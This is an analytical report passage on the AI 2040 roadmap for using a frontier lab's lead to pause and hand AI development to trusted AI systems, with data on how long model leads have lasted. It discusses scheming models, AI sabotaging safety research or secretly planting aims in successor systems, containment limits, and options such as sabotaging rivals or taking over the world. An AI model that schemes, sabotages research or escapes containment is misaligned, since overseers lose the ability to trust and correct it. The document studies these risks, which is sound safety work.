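Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is in the lead, and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. These leaders still lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so no company has yet shown that it fits this description.

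The company is one to twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, which may be American or foreign. If the company keeps one month in reserve for the period after the handoff, a twelve-month lead leaves eleven months for a pause. With a one-month lead, it must choose between a pause and a reserve, and it has to do most of its safety work while still racing.

The same advice applies if the US government regulates its own companies as strictly as it can without losing to China, and is unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects. In that case, the lead that matters is the US lead over China.

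### Four phases

| Phase | Starts when | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | Develops safety methods and tests before it needs them |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes research labour more than three times as fast, or can do nearly all of a fairly senior research engineer's job | Keeps improving its models, contains the risk from them, and gets as much safety work out of them as it can |
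| Pause | A model is capable enough for a handoff | Stops raising general capability and makes the model trustworthy |
| After handoff | The company lets AI systems run AI development | Leaves the overall strategy to those systems |

During the preparation phase, AI systems are too weak to pose a major existential danger by themselves or to transform safety research. This phase may not last long. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and the second phase would begin before that.

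Elicitation means getting a model to use abilities it already has. It matters in the second phase because AI systems may do much worse on the open-ended questions in safety research than on tasks with clear scores. The company uses AI systems for both kinds of work and for persuading governments to act. Until the handoff, it relies on safeguards that limit what these systems can do and monitor them, so that a misaligned one can't cause a catastrophe.

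Greenblatt and Larsen plan this phase around a middling case in which the company hasn't caught its current models scheming but can't rule it out, partly because the models do some of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. If the company catches a model scheming, they want it to tell the public, reconsider how it uses its models, and use the evidence to argue for an international deal. But they warn that the government may not be convinced, so the company has to be ready for a situation in which it repeatedly catches its models misbehaving and keeps using them.

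### The two thresholds

The pause begins at a level of capability that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, for "minimum handoff". An AI system at this level has enough general ability to take over both AI research and the accompanying safety work, though the company may still have to improve a few of the system's narrow skills. The company may also not yet have any reason to trust the system, so a handoff becomes possible at Min-H but may not be wise until much later.

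The other threshold, Max-C, is the most capable system the company's safeguards can contain. A more capable system either could defeat the safeguards or would require safeguards so burdensome that using it would not be worthwhile.

Much of the plan depends on Max-C being higher than Min-H, which Greenblatt and Larsen expect but aren't sure of. If it is, the company can build a system capable of taking charge, keep it contained, and spend the pause deciding whether to trust it. Otherwise, systems in some range of capability would be too strong to contain but too weak to take charge, and a company that wanted to hand off would have to cross that range without effective safeguards.

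It is also unclear how advanced a system at Min-H would be. Larsen gives an 80% interval of it making AI research 5 to 100 times as fast. The higher figures apply if safety research needs conceptual work that AI is comparatively bad at, because by the time AI could do that work, it would be far more capable at everything else.

Redwood Research has a related worry that the least capable AI able to safely take over safety research might already be extremely powerful. Some safety research problems have very little data, so an AI may need to learn from a few examples as well as a top human expert does. An AI that learns that efficiently could also train on far more material than a person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman.

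### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to wait for Min-H before pausing, rather than pause as soon as AI becomes useful for research, because a month of lead produces more safety research when better AI systems do the work. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* uses the same reasoning but would let a developer start slowing down at a threefold speed-up of research, which is only the start of Greenblatt and Larsen's second phase.

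Suppose a company has enough lead to pause for four months. The speeds here are illustrative. If it pauses early, when AI makes safety work 1.5 times as fast, it gets 6 months' worth of research. If it waits until AI makes the work four times as fast, it gets 16 months' worth. Either pause uses up four months of lead, so waiting gains the company ten months of research.

The result changes if people still have to do half of the work at normal speed, for instance to understand and check the AI systems' output. At the later date, a month's worth of research then takes half a month of human work and an eighth of a month of AI work.

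| | AI speeds up all of the work | People do half at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early pause (AI 1.5 times as fast) | 6 months of research | 4.8 months |
| Late pause (AI four times as fast) | 16 months | 6.4 months |

With this much human work, waiting gains only 1.6 months of research, which removes most of the case for it. Even with infinitely fast AI, this pause could yield no more than eight months of research. If people had to do only a tenth of the work, an early pause would yield 5.7 months of research and a late one 12.3, so waiting would gain 6.6 months. The case for a late pause therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do.

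Greenblatt's own guesses support waiting. He expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, between the start of the second phase and the point where AI makes research 15 times as fast. After that point, he expects safety work to fall slightly further behind. In one of his estimates, he raises the speed-up of AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up of safety research, so making AI research 3 times as fast makes safety research 1.9 times as fast, and making it 15 times as fast makes safety research 5.1 times as fast. His guesses cover safety research as a whole, so they should already allow for some human delay.

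But human time is also central to Greenblatt's argument against going beyond Min-H. He and Larsen expect human understanding to limit how fast the company could safely use smarter systems. Redwood Research likewise argues that if people need a few months to work out how to hand off safely, it hardly matters whether the AI systems taking over are 20 or 500 times as fast as people. The more human time limits the pace, the less the company gains by waiting for Min-H.

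The company also has reason to wait because it must test and align the particular system it will hand off to, which it can't do before that system exists. Research on a much weaker model might not carry over. Some of the pause therefore has to come at Min-H, but the rest could come earlier. If the company in the example paused for two months early and two months late, it would get 11 months of research instead of 16, or 5.6 instead of 6.4 if people did half the work. In the second case, splitting the pause loses less than a month of research and gives people an earlier chance to notice that something is wrong.

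Waiting is also risky, because the company has to train and use every model on the way to Min-H. The plan makes sense only if training and using those models is much less risky than what comes afterwards. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control at this stage in return for more time at the threshold, but no experiment has shown that this trade is worthwhile.

The company can reduce the human bottleneck before the pause begins by having people draft the tests, agree on what evidence would justify a handoff and learn to judge AI research. This takes staff and compute, but it uses up much less of the lead than doing the same work during the pause, because capability work continues in the meantime.

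### When to choose a different pace

A company with an unusually large lead can use some of it to pause before Min-H and still have enough time at Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is unlikely under Plan C, where the lead is at most a year.

Weak security can also justify slowing down early. Suppose a Chinese developer keeps up with the American leader only by copying leaked models and methods, and would advance at a fifth of the leader's speed on its own. If the leader slows to that speed, it takes five years to make what would have been one year of progress, and the Chinese developer gets no closer. Greenblatt and Larsen call this approach "China match" and think the slowdown has essentially no downside. It works only if the other American companies slow down too.

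Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to national policy. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

The slowdown starts to have a downside once a rival can use stolen models to do research, which happens roughly as models approach Min-H. China match could therefore gain years at lower levels of capability, but would be much less reliable near Min-H, where the plan most needs time.

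Greenblatt and Larsen also describe cases in which the company should go beyond Min-H without handing off. It might have an alignment method it trusts for smarter systems, or find that its AI's ability, rather than human understanding, is limiting the research. In a desperate situation, such as Plan D, the safety team can't stop the scaling and has to do its research with whatever models it gets.

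### Buying more time

The length of the lead isn't entirely fixed. From the second phase onwards, Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to use some of its AI labour to gain time by making governments more willing to slow AI down and making it easier for them to do so. If this works, the company may be able to move from Plan C to Plan B or even Plan A.

Verification technology is one of the main ways to do this, and any deal like the one in *AI 2040* would need it. AI systems could help design chips with built-in limits, look for secret projects, or improve monitoring devices that protect commercial and military secrets by showing the other side only whether a data centre is keeping to the rules.

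AI is better suited to verification than to much of alignment research, because one team can build an inspection method while another tries to cheat it, and people can see who succeeded. AI is therefore more likely to really speed up verification. Verification also looks affordable. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's case, the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

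Astral Codex Ten allows a year or two for work on monitoring equipment. Even if AI made all of that work four times as fast, it would take three to six months, which would use up most of a four-month pause or outlast it. Governments would then need time to negotiate, and to install the equipment. The company therefore has to start this work during preparation, and Kokotajlo thinks AI companies should already be setting up divisions for it.

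Greenblatt and Larsen also list riskier ways to gain time, including cyber operations and weapons that could threaten a rival's data centres. They call the weapons work obviously dangerous, partly because misaligned AI could seize the weapons. Many of these methods would also need AI considerably more capable than the systems that exist when the second phase begins.

### Why hand off at all

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that a company that wanted to keep people in charge and have them check everything could do so for long against a fast-moving rival. As a rough illustration, suppose the company has three months left, and aligning the next systems and dealing with outside threats would take people 25 years. To finish in time, AI systems would have to work 100 times as fast as people. If people had to follow even a tenth of that work at their own speed, the checking alone would take two and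 a half years.

Handing the work over to AI systems removes this delay, but people could then no longer stop the systems if they turned out to be scheming. The company should therefore hand it over only to systems it has good reason to trust.

Redwood Research wants those systems to be only slightly above the minimum capability for the job. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee during training. Systems about as capable as top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people, so speed isn't a good reason to prefer more capable ones. The expert-level systems could also spend a long time, by their own standards, deciding whether to build and trust something smarter.

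Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to raise capability too quickly and put off the handoff to AI for too long, because a handoff sounds more frightening than training another model. People would then lose track of what their AI systems were doing, and companies would hand over control without deciding to. Greenblatt and Larsen think a deliberate handoff to a weaker system would be safer.

Delaying the decision can also make it harder. If the company spends so long on evaluation that its current systems can no longer deal with the rival in time, it has to train more capable ones. Building and evaluating those takes more time, during which the rival gets closer.

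There is still a case for waiting. A government might step in or a competitor might stumble, and a company whose handoff goes wrong early loses those chances. This matters most for a company that isn't sure its rival is about to cause a disaster.

### What must be true of the systems

The first AI systems don't have to be perfect if they can improve their successors. Redwood Research calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". AI systems are in it if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the systems they build are better than they are in all three respects, and if they avoid causing a catastrophe along the way.

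Each generation should be better than the last, because a constant risk accumulates. If every generation has a 5% chance of going disastrously wrong, the chance of disaster within ten generations is about 40%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the total stays just under 10%.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach. Redwood Research suggests aiming for the judgement of top human safety researchers, applied with as much effort as they would make. Experts disagree sharply about AI risk, so it isn't obvious that their level of judgement is enough. Greenblatt thinks AI systems that reasoned as well as Rohin Shah or Kokotajlo would probably be good enough, even though they disagree with each other about a great deal. The systems could investigate many opposing views at once, and new evidence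 would settle some of the disputes.

The systems must also stay trustworthy through the equivalent of decades of human work, during which they will learn and change. Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting systems to safely match experts for about a month, and that systems that can do this could extend the period themselves.

To find out whether a system meets these conditions, the company has to make sure that its tests aren't misleading. They could be if the system is scheming, or if an outsider has tampered with its training to give it hidden loyalties. If the company can rule out both, it can build tests of alignment and judgement and improve the system until it passes. It should keep some kinds of test out of training, so that passing shows more than familiarity with the questions.

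Testing judgement is difficult because nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter most. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest checking whether a system can rediscover research that its training data didn't include, or whether a system that knows only what people knew in 2005 proposes strategies for AI that look sensible now. Success would be encouraging, but people would still have to infer how the system would handle unsolved problems.

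The company could also train its systems to do hard conceptual work better. A less capable system might then qualify for the handoff, which would preserve more of the lead and lower the risk of scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this training is capability research and could speed up the race. The training might also make a system better at reflecting on its aims and discovering that they differ from its developer's.

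The company hands off to its AI systems when its best guess is that trusting them is better than the alternatives, so the roadmap sets no fixed standard of safety. Redwood Research concedes that handing off on this basis might eventually be extremely risky as time runs out. As a rival gets closer, the alternatives get worse and the company will accept weaker evidence. A safety case is meant to prevent this. Redwood Research would prefer to require something like one before each increase in capability, but doesn't expect companies to have enough time.

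### Keeping some of the lead for afterwards

How long the remaining lead lasts after the handoff depends on how much effort the AI systems have to put into alignment. The following figures assume that the rival moves as fast as the leader would if it spent no effort on alignment, and that progress is proportional to the effort spent on capability. If alignment takes a tenth as much effort as capability work, a one-month lead lasts eleven months. If it takes the same effort, the leader moves at half speed and the lead lasts two months. If it takes ten times as much, the lead lasts less than five weeks. Redwood Research considers anything from almost no effort to ten times as much possible, though it hopes the effort needed will fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

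If a company used its whole lead to prepare the handoff, its systems would then have to cut back on alignment immediately or let a rival pass them. The company therefore has to judge how to divide its lead based on uncertain evidence. It has reason to lengthen the pause if there are signs that its systems may be scheming, and to shorten it if there are signs that a rival is catching up.

The systems can also try to make the race less dangerous. If they find an alignment method that takes few resources and works for much more capable AI, they can share it with everyone. If the method takes many resources, competitors may refuse to use it, and the systems would have to stay ahead of them, seek regulation that holds them back, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen note that, at the extreme, sabotage could mean the leading company taking over the world. That would avoid a takeover by misaligned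 AI, but it would produce the concentration of power that *AI 2040* is meant to prevent.

### Are a few months enough?

Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2040* with Greenblatt and Larsen, told Rodriguez that a few months probably aren't enough to solve alignment. He expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design, and these delays would add up. Scheming AIs could also hide some failures until it is too late to fix them, so the developer can't count on learning from repeated attempts. He also thinks aligning a superintelligence will probably take at least some extra time, so it couldn't be built at the maximum possible speed.

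Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade of research by people alone would be enough. To fit ten years of research into a four-month pause, AI would have to make the research 30 times as fast overall. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at normal speed, the pause could yield at most 40 months of research.

The roadmap only requires the company to use the pause to make the first systems good enough to take over the work of aligning superintelligence. Kokotajlo finds a version of this plausible, in which a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking at 100 times human speed, might solve the problem in a few years. Redwood Research tentatively thinks one month of lead would suffice after a good handoff. Its estimate is much shorter partly because it expects the systems to gain more time once they are in charge, by making deals or holding rivals back. If they can't, the one-month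 estimate looks far too optimistic.

Redwood Research's estimate also suggests where Greenblatt and Larsen expect the plan to fail. If a good handoff gives a 90% chance of success but a takeover is more likely than not overall, the chance of reaching a good handoff can't be much above 55%. On those assumptions, most of the risk comes from the months before the handoff and the decision to trust the systems, which is the stage the lead has to provide time for.

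### Alternatives to a handoff

If alignment looks too hard, the company may want to avoid a handoff altogether. It could keep improving its systems up to Max-C, the most capable level it can contain, and use them for something else.

It might use them to make people better able to manage AI. Greenblatt and Larsen consider whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, the most promising route. Emulated people could work at AI speed without anyone having to trust an AI's judgement. With very low confidence, they guess that this would take three to five years from the arrival of fairly powerful AI and an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars. A company with a year's lead can't wait that long, and Greenblatt and Larsen call the idea almost hopeless under Plan C.

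Another option is to use contained AI to build a military advantage and then force rivals to wait. This would need the government's support, so it fits Plan B better than it fits a company acting alone.

The company could also stop and let others overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". It would move all its resources to safety research and handoff preparation and offer the results to whoever took the lead. By giving up its position, it would also give governments and competitors credible evidence that it believed its own warnings. OpenAI's Charter promised something similar, but only if a careful rival was close to building AGI, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen consider stopping even without such a rival.

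The main objection to sharing methods with a less careful rival is that the rival might not use them, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen take this objection seriously, but warn that it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to stay ahead.

Whether stopping makes sense depends largely on how likely the rival that takes the lead is to use the company's methods. For example, the risk of catastrophe might be 40% if the company carries on, 60% if it stops and the rival ignores its methods, and 30% if it stops and the rival uses them well. With these made-up figures, stopping is safer only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to use the methods well. If stopping also persuaded governments to act, a lower chance would be enough.

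Greenblatt and Larsen think it quite plausible that, in hindsight, stopping will look like the obviously moral choice. They also think stopping is very unlikely, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

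## How long leads have been in practice

Karnofsky's scenario, Redwood Research's Plan C and the AI 2040 roadmap all assume that a careful developer has a lead of months that it can give up. Models released since 2023 provide some evidence of how long leads last.

The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score that Shah would watch for signs of an acceleration. Any one benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI avoids this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, now more than 50 of them, and fitting a curve to each:

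expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's overall capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR.

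### How long first place lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has stayed on top for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but companies often overtook their own models. In the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, first place passed from one company to another only nine times in that period. OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four models in a row.

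A developer that wants to pause needs to know something else, which is how long another company takes to match its best model. The September scores give an answer for the 16 models that took first place after GPT-4 and before June 2026. The median is 90 days, or about three months, and the range runs from 16 days to 216. The most recent cases are:

| Leading model | Released | First match by another company | Days |
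|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 |
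| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

OpenAI led for six months from December 2025, but it was never much more than four months ahead. It kept its lead by continuing to release better models, which it could not have done during a long pause.

### Turning a gap in score into time

Before a rival catches up, one can estimate the lead by dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best scores have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one point represents about three and a half weeks of progress. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, scored 165, which implies a lead of about seven weeks.

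This assumes the rival advances at the average speed of the frontier. If it advanced half as fast, a two-point lead would last 14 weeks. If AI made everyone's progress ten times as fast, the lead would last five days.

Two points is also a small gap for this index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, is more than six points wide, or about five months of progress. Models that took the same tests probably share some of the error, so comparisons between them may be more reliable than the interval suggests. Even so, a two-point gap doesn't show clearly who is ahead.

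The scores also change when Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks and recalculates all its estimates. Shifts of about a point are common, and some are larger. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6. By September, GPT-5.5 Pro had risen to 161.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fallen to 154.6. GPT-5.5 Pro's estimated lead therefore grew from about nine weeks to nearly six months, although neither model had changed.

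Re-estimating scores can also change the length of past leads. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after OpenAI's o3 and scored slightly above it in the May data, so o3's lead lasted 84 days. In the September data, Grok 4 scored slightly below o3, whose lead grew to 216 days, the longest of the 16. A difference of about 0.3 points was enough to cause this change.

Other indices can also disagree about who leads. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, rated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as tied. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 put Anthropic clearly ahead later that month, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

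### The lead over open-weight models

Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model. The gap between these models and the best closed ones therefore shows how long a developer stays ahead of everyone else, not just its closest competitors.

From January to May 2026, open-weight models were on average four months behind the closed frontier, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was eight points, or more than six months of progress at 15 points a year. The four-month estimate is lower because it uses a generous test, under which an open model has caught up with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the simulated re-estimates of their scores. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the gap is six months.

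Both figures may be too low. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and the models do worse on private ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. One of the longer tests was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

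AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The overall gap of four to seven months is narrower than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general gap, however, had grown slightly from an average of three months over 2023–2025.

AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, or to predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps. Its lag shows how long ago the leaders were at its level, but a developer deciding whether to pause needs to know how long rivals will take to reach the leaders' present level. That could take much longer if the leaders have found something that is hard to copy.

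### The American lead over China

The American lead over China is similar to the lead over open-weight models, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In the more recent September scores, five American models ranked first between August 2025 and February 2026, and Chinese developers took five to eight months to match each of them. The last of the five, GPT-5.3 Codex, stayed ahead of Chinese models for 161 days, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By mid-August no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then more than five months old.

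China looks closer if its lag is counted from the date the American frontier first passed a Chinese model's score. The frontier passed Kimi K3's score in March 2026, 4.4 months before Kimi K3 was released. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is therefore slightly high for public models.

The gap may be larger on difficult tasks. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on exploiting real flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain why. Distillation could let a developer copy much of a rival's benchmark performance without gaining the ability to do the hardest work.

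### Public leads and internal leads

All these figures concern models that companies have released or let others test. A company planning a pause needs to compare companies' best internal models, because those are the ones they can use for research.

The two kinds of lead differ if companies hold their models back for different lengths of time:

internal lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay

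Suppose a leader releases a model three months before a rival releases one that matches it. If the leader had kept its model private for four months and the rival had kept its own private for one, the leader was six months ahead. If those delays were swapped, the two were level.

Some delays have been long enough to make this difference. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it nearly four months later, in April 2025. In 2026 Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who used it to find and fix software flaws before the public release (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The September scores do not include Mythos Preview, so they show OpenAI first throughout that spring even though Anthropic may have had the better model. They also can't include a model a company decides not to release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

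A leader may have more time than the public record suggests, but the shortest public leads indicate that it may also have less. OpenAI overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days and Gemini 3 Pro after 23. Because a large training run can take three months or more, OpenAI must have been well advanced with its own models when Google released these, and may have nearly finished them. Google's internal lead was probably close to zero in both cases, if it had one at all.

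A company can also choose when to release a finished model, for example just after a rival's launch. Changes in first place that result from such commercial decisions reveal little about whose research is ahead. The median of 90 days is therefore a rough guide to internal leads, and could be too long or too short.

### Can a lead grow by itself?

Past leads may be a poor guide to the critical period if AI systems start doing the research that improves them. The company whose systems were best at research would then improve them fastest and might extend its lead. Anthropic's count of its AI-led research suggests that this process could have begun. But a rival with similar systems would speed up too, so the lead, measured in months, would grow only if the leader sped up more. It might do so if it had more chips or kept its best system for internal use.

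The public scores show no sign of this yet. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's trend gives 165.3 for early September 2026, with a 90% range of 162 to 171, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is well within that range. Leads over the nearest company didn't lengthen during 2026 either. GPT-5.2 Pro led for 126 days, GPT-5.5 Pro for 47, and then Claude Fable 5 for 86.

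Progress can be fast even when this index rises in a straight line. If five points still correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks, a rise of 14 points a year makes those tasks about seven times as long each year. AI led very little of the research for most of this period, so the record doesn't rule out a lead that grows once AI does most of the research.

### Can a rival erase a lead?

A leader can also lose its advantage much faster than these averages suggest. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, took first place in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was the first model from another company to match it, 130 days later. R1 was open-weight, so from that day anyone could download a model at that level, including developers that had been much further behind than DeepSeek.

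Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which a leader can't fully prevent while it sells access to its model. Withholding the model would help, but the leader would give up income. Kimi K3's weak results on exploits suggest that distillation has limits, if distillation is the explanation.

Stolen weights have no such limits, since the thief gets the model itself. The theft might never show up in a public ranking, because a thief has no reason to release the copy or submit it for testing. The number of such thefts is unknown, so security has to be a separate condition, however long the measured lead is.

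### The leads that the plans suppose

Magma, the company in Karnofsky's scenario, has a lead of more than six months. Since 2023, only GPT-4 has clearly been that far ahead of every other company's released models. Plan C uses a lead of two to nine months. Of the 16 leads after GPT-4's, 10 lasted more than two months, but only eight were long enough to also leave a month in reserve for after the handoff. Fourteen of the 16 fall within the AI 2040 roadmap's range of one to twelve months, mostly near the bottom.

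Plan B's lead of one to three years is longer than the measured American lead over China, so the US government would have to extend that lead. Plan A replaces the lead with a treaty. Bowman's checklist only requires a company to be near the front, which fits the record well. Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't specify how long a lead should be. Anthropic promises to delay only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead. A gap of seven weeks would hardly provide that, especially on an index whose re-estimates can move a score by more than two points.

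## Where the plans agree and where they differ

The rows for Plans A to E follow Greenblatt's five tiers. *AI 2040* develops Plan A, and the AI 2040 roadmap develops Plan C.

| Plan | Lead assumed | Who provides it | Use of the lead | What triggers slowing | How the period ends | If the lead is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma scenario | Six months to two years | The company, or rivals who are equally cautious | Alignment, testing and security | A nearly transformative system that Magma doesn't yet trust | Magma deploys systems it trusts and tries to stay ahead | Magma may deploy despite real risk, as a last resort |
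| Bowman's *Checklist* | At or near the front; length not stated | The company | Safety research by early AI systems | The developer's own safety limits | AI and staff solve the core alignment problems | A pause may threaten the company's survival |
| Anthropic's policy | "Significant"; length not stated | The company | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | The argument is ready, or the lead shrinks | The commitment lapses |
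| Google DeepMind's approach | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Safety work that isn't ready for a foreseen danger | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's documents | Not stated | Not stated | Safeguards and alignment tests, in the 2026 pauses | Missing safeguards or unacceptable risk | OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient | The promise to slow still applies |
| Plan A | About ten years | The US and China, by treaty | Alignment research by AI under a shared capability limit | The treaty | A handoff around 2040 | In effect, Plans B to E |
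| Plan B | One to three years | The US government | Focused safety work | Not stated | Not stated | In effect, Plan C |
| Plan C | Two to nine months; one to twelve in the roadmap | The leading company | Making AI systems trustworthy enough to take over | AI capable enough for a handoff | A deliberate handoff, with some lead in reserve | In effect, Plan D, or stopping and sharing its methods |
| Plan D | Little or none | Nobody | Safety research by a small team | Nothing | A makeshift handoff | The plan already assumes this |
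| Plan E | None | Nobody | Raising political will | Nothing | Not stated | The plan already assumes this |

None of the three companies' documents gives the length of the lead in months. The plans that do come from people writing on their own behalf or for independent groups.

### The shared bet on AI researchers

Almost every plan relies on AI systems to do much of the safety work, though to different degrees. Bowman's schedule and the roadmap's both depend on this. One Google DeepMind researcher objects to the common claim that every company plans to have AI do its alignment homework, and compares using AI to hiring. A manager wants the most competent people, even those more competent than the manager, but has to guard against people whose work only looks good. The researcher accepts that this danger is greater with AI.

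A company with a few months of lead has little choice, since people working at normal speed could do only a few months of research in that time. No one knows how much protection each month of lead provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explores this with an economic model of a company that promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling, and to reach each level of capability at most 12 months late so that a rival can't overtake it.

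In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its compute into safety, or about 17 months in all. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months at most. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company would need about 34 months and couldn't keep both promises. The inputs are AI Futures Project's judgements, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but they show how a plan could become impossible if safety research went moderately worse than expected.

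AI systems that do research might disappoint because, like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, they are bad at questions with no set measure of success. People could then do the missing work, but probably not before a company's lead runs out.

Scheming systems would cause more trouble. According to the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that AI systems will secretly plant their own aims in their successors, since developers will use current systems to write code and training data for the next ones. They worry next most that systems will sabotage safety research. A developer that misses the sabotage may hand over to systems that have deceived it. If it notices only that the research isn't making progress, it may have to gamble on systems without a good safety case.

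Having many plans gives little protection here, because they all rely on similar models to do the research. If AI can't do it at one company, it probably can't at the others. Anthropic's promise to delay would then hold only until its lead ran out, and DeepMind could contain its models but not trust them to build better ones. Under Plan A, people could continue the research for as long as the treaty lasted. Without a treaty, the best remaining use of AI labour may be Karnofsky's suggested fallback of demonstrating the danger and persuading governments to provide more time.

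### Slow down early or late

Greenblatt and Larsen want to slow down late because better AI systems will then get more research done each month. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay about whether to stop the AI race or try to make it go well, gives a political argument for waiting. Governments may refuse a serious pause until they have seen a frightening demonstration. On this view, a company should build the demonstration, use it to rally world leaders, and only then give up its lead. The commenter adds that a pause may become less stable the longer it lasts, which is another reason not to begin too soon.

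Gan's model provides a good argument for slowing early. It separates the danger of using a capable system, which adds up every month, from the danger of training a more capable one. A pause removes only the danger from training. The danger from use continues, and it is greater in a late pause because the system is more capable by then. A late pause also can't undo risks the company has already taken.

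A company may lose less from an early delay than it seems to, because its compute keeps growing. In the scenario, compute quadruples every year and capability research normally gets half of it. A company that spends the first year on safety can then follow the full-speed schedule a year late with only an eighth of its compute, and put the rest into safety. Gan finds that such a policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the company to keep both promises. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

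The policy depends on having a year to spare, but the median public lead since GPT-4 has been about three months. Gan models the rival only as a fixed limit on delay, so the rival can't respond to what the company does. The policy also works less well if early research is less productive or its results don't apply to later systems.

Whether to slow early therefore depends mostly on how well safety research carries over to later models. Researchers can measure this by developing a method on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next. If most methods still work, waiting for AIs that are better at research gains less than Greenblatt and Larsen expect.

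### Fix thresholds in advance or adjust as evidence comes

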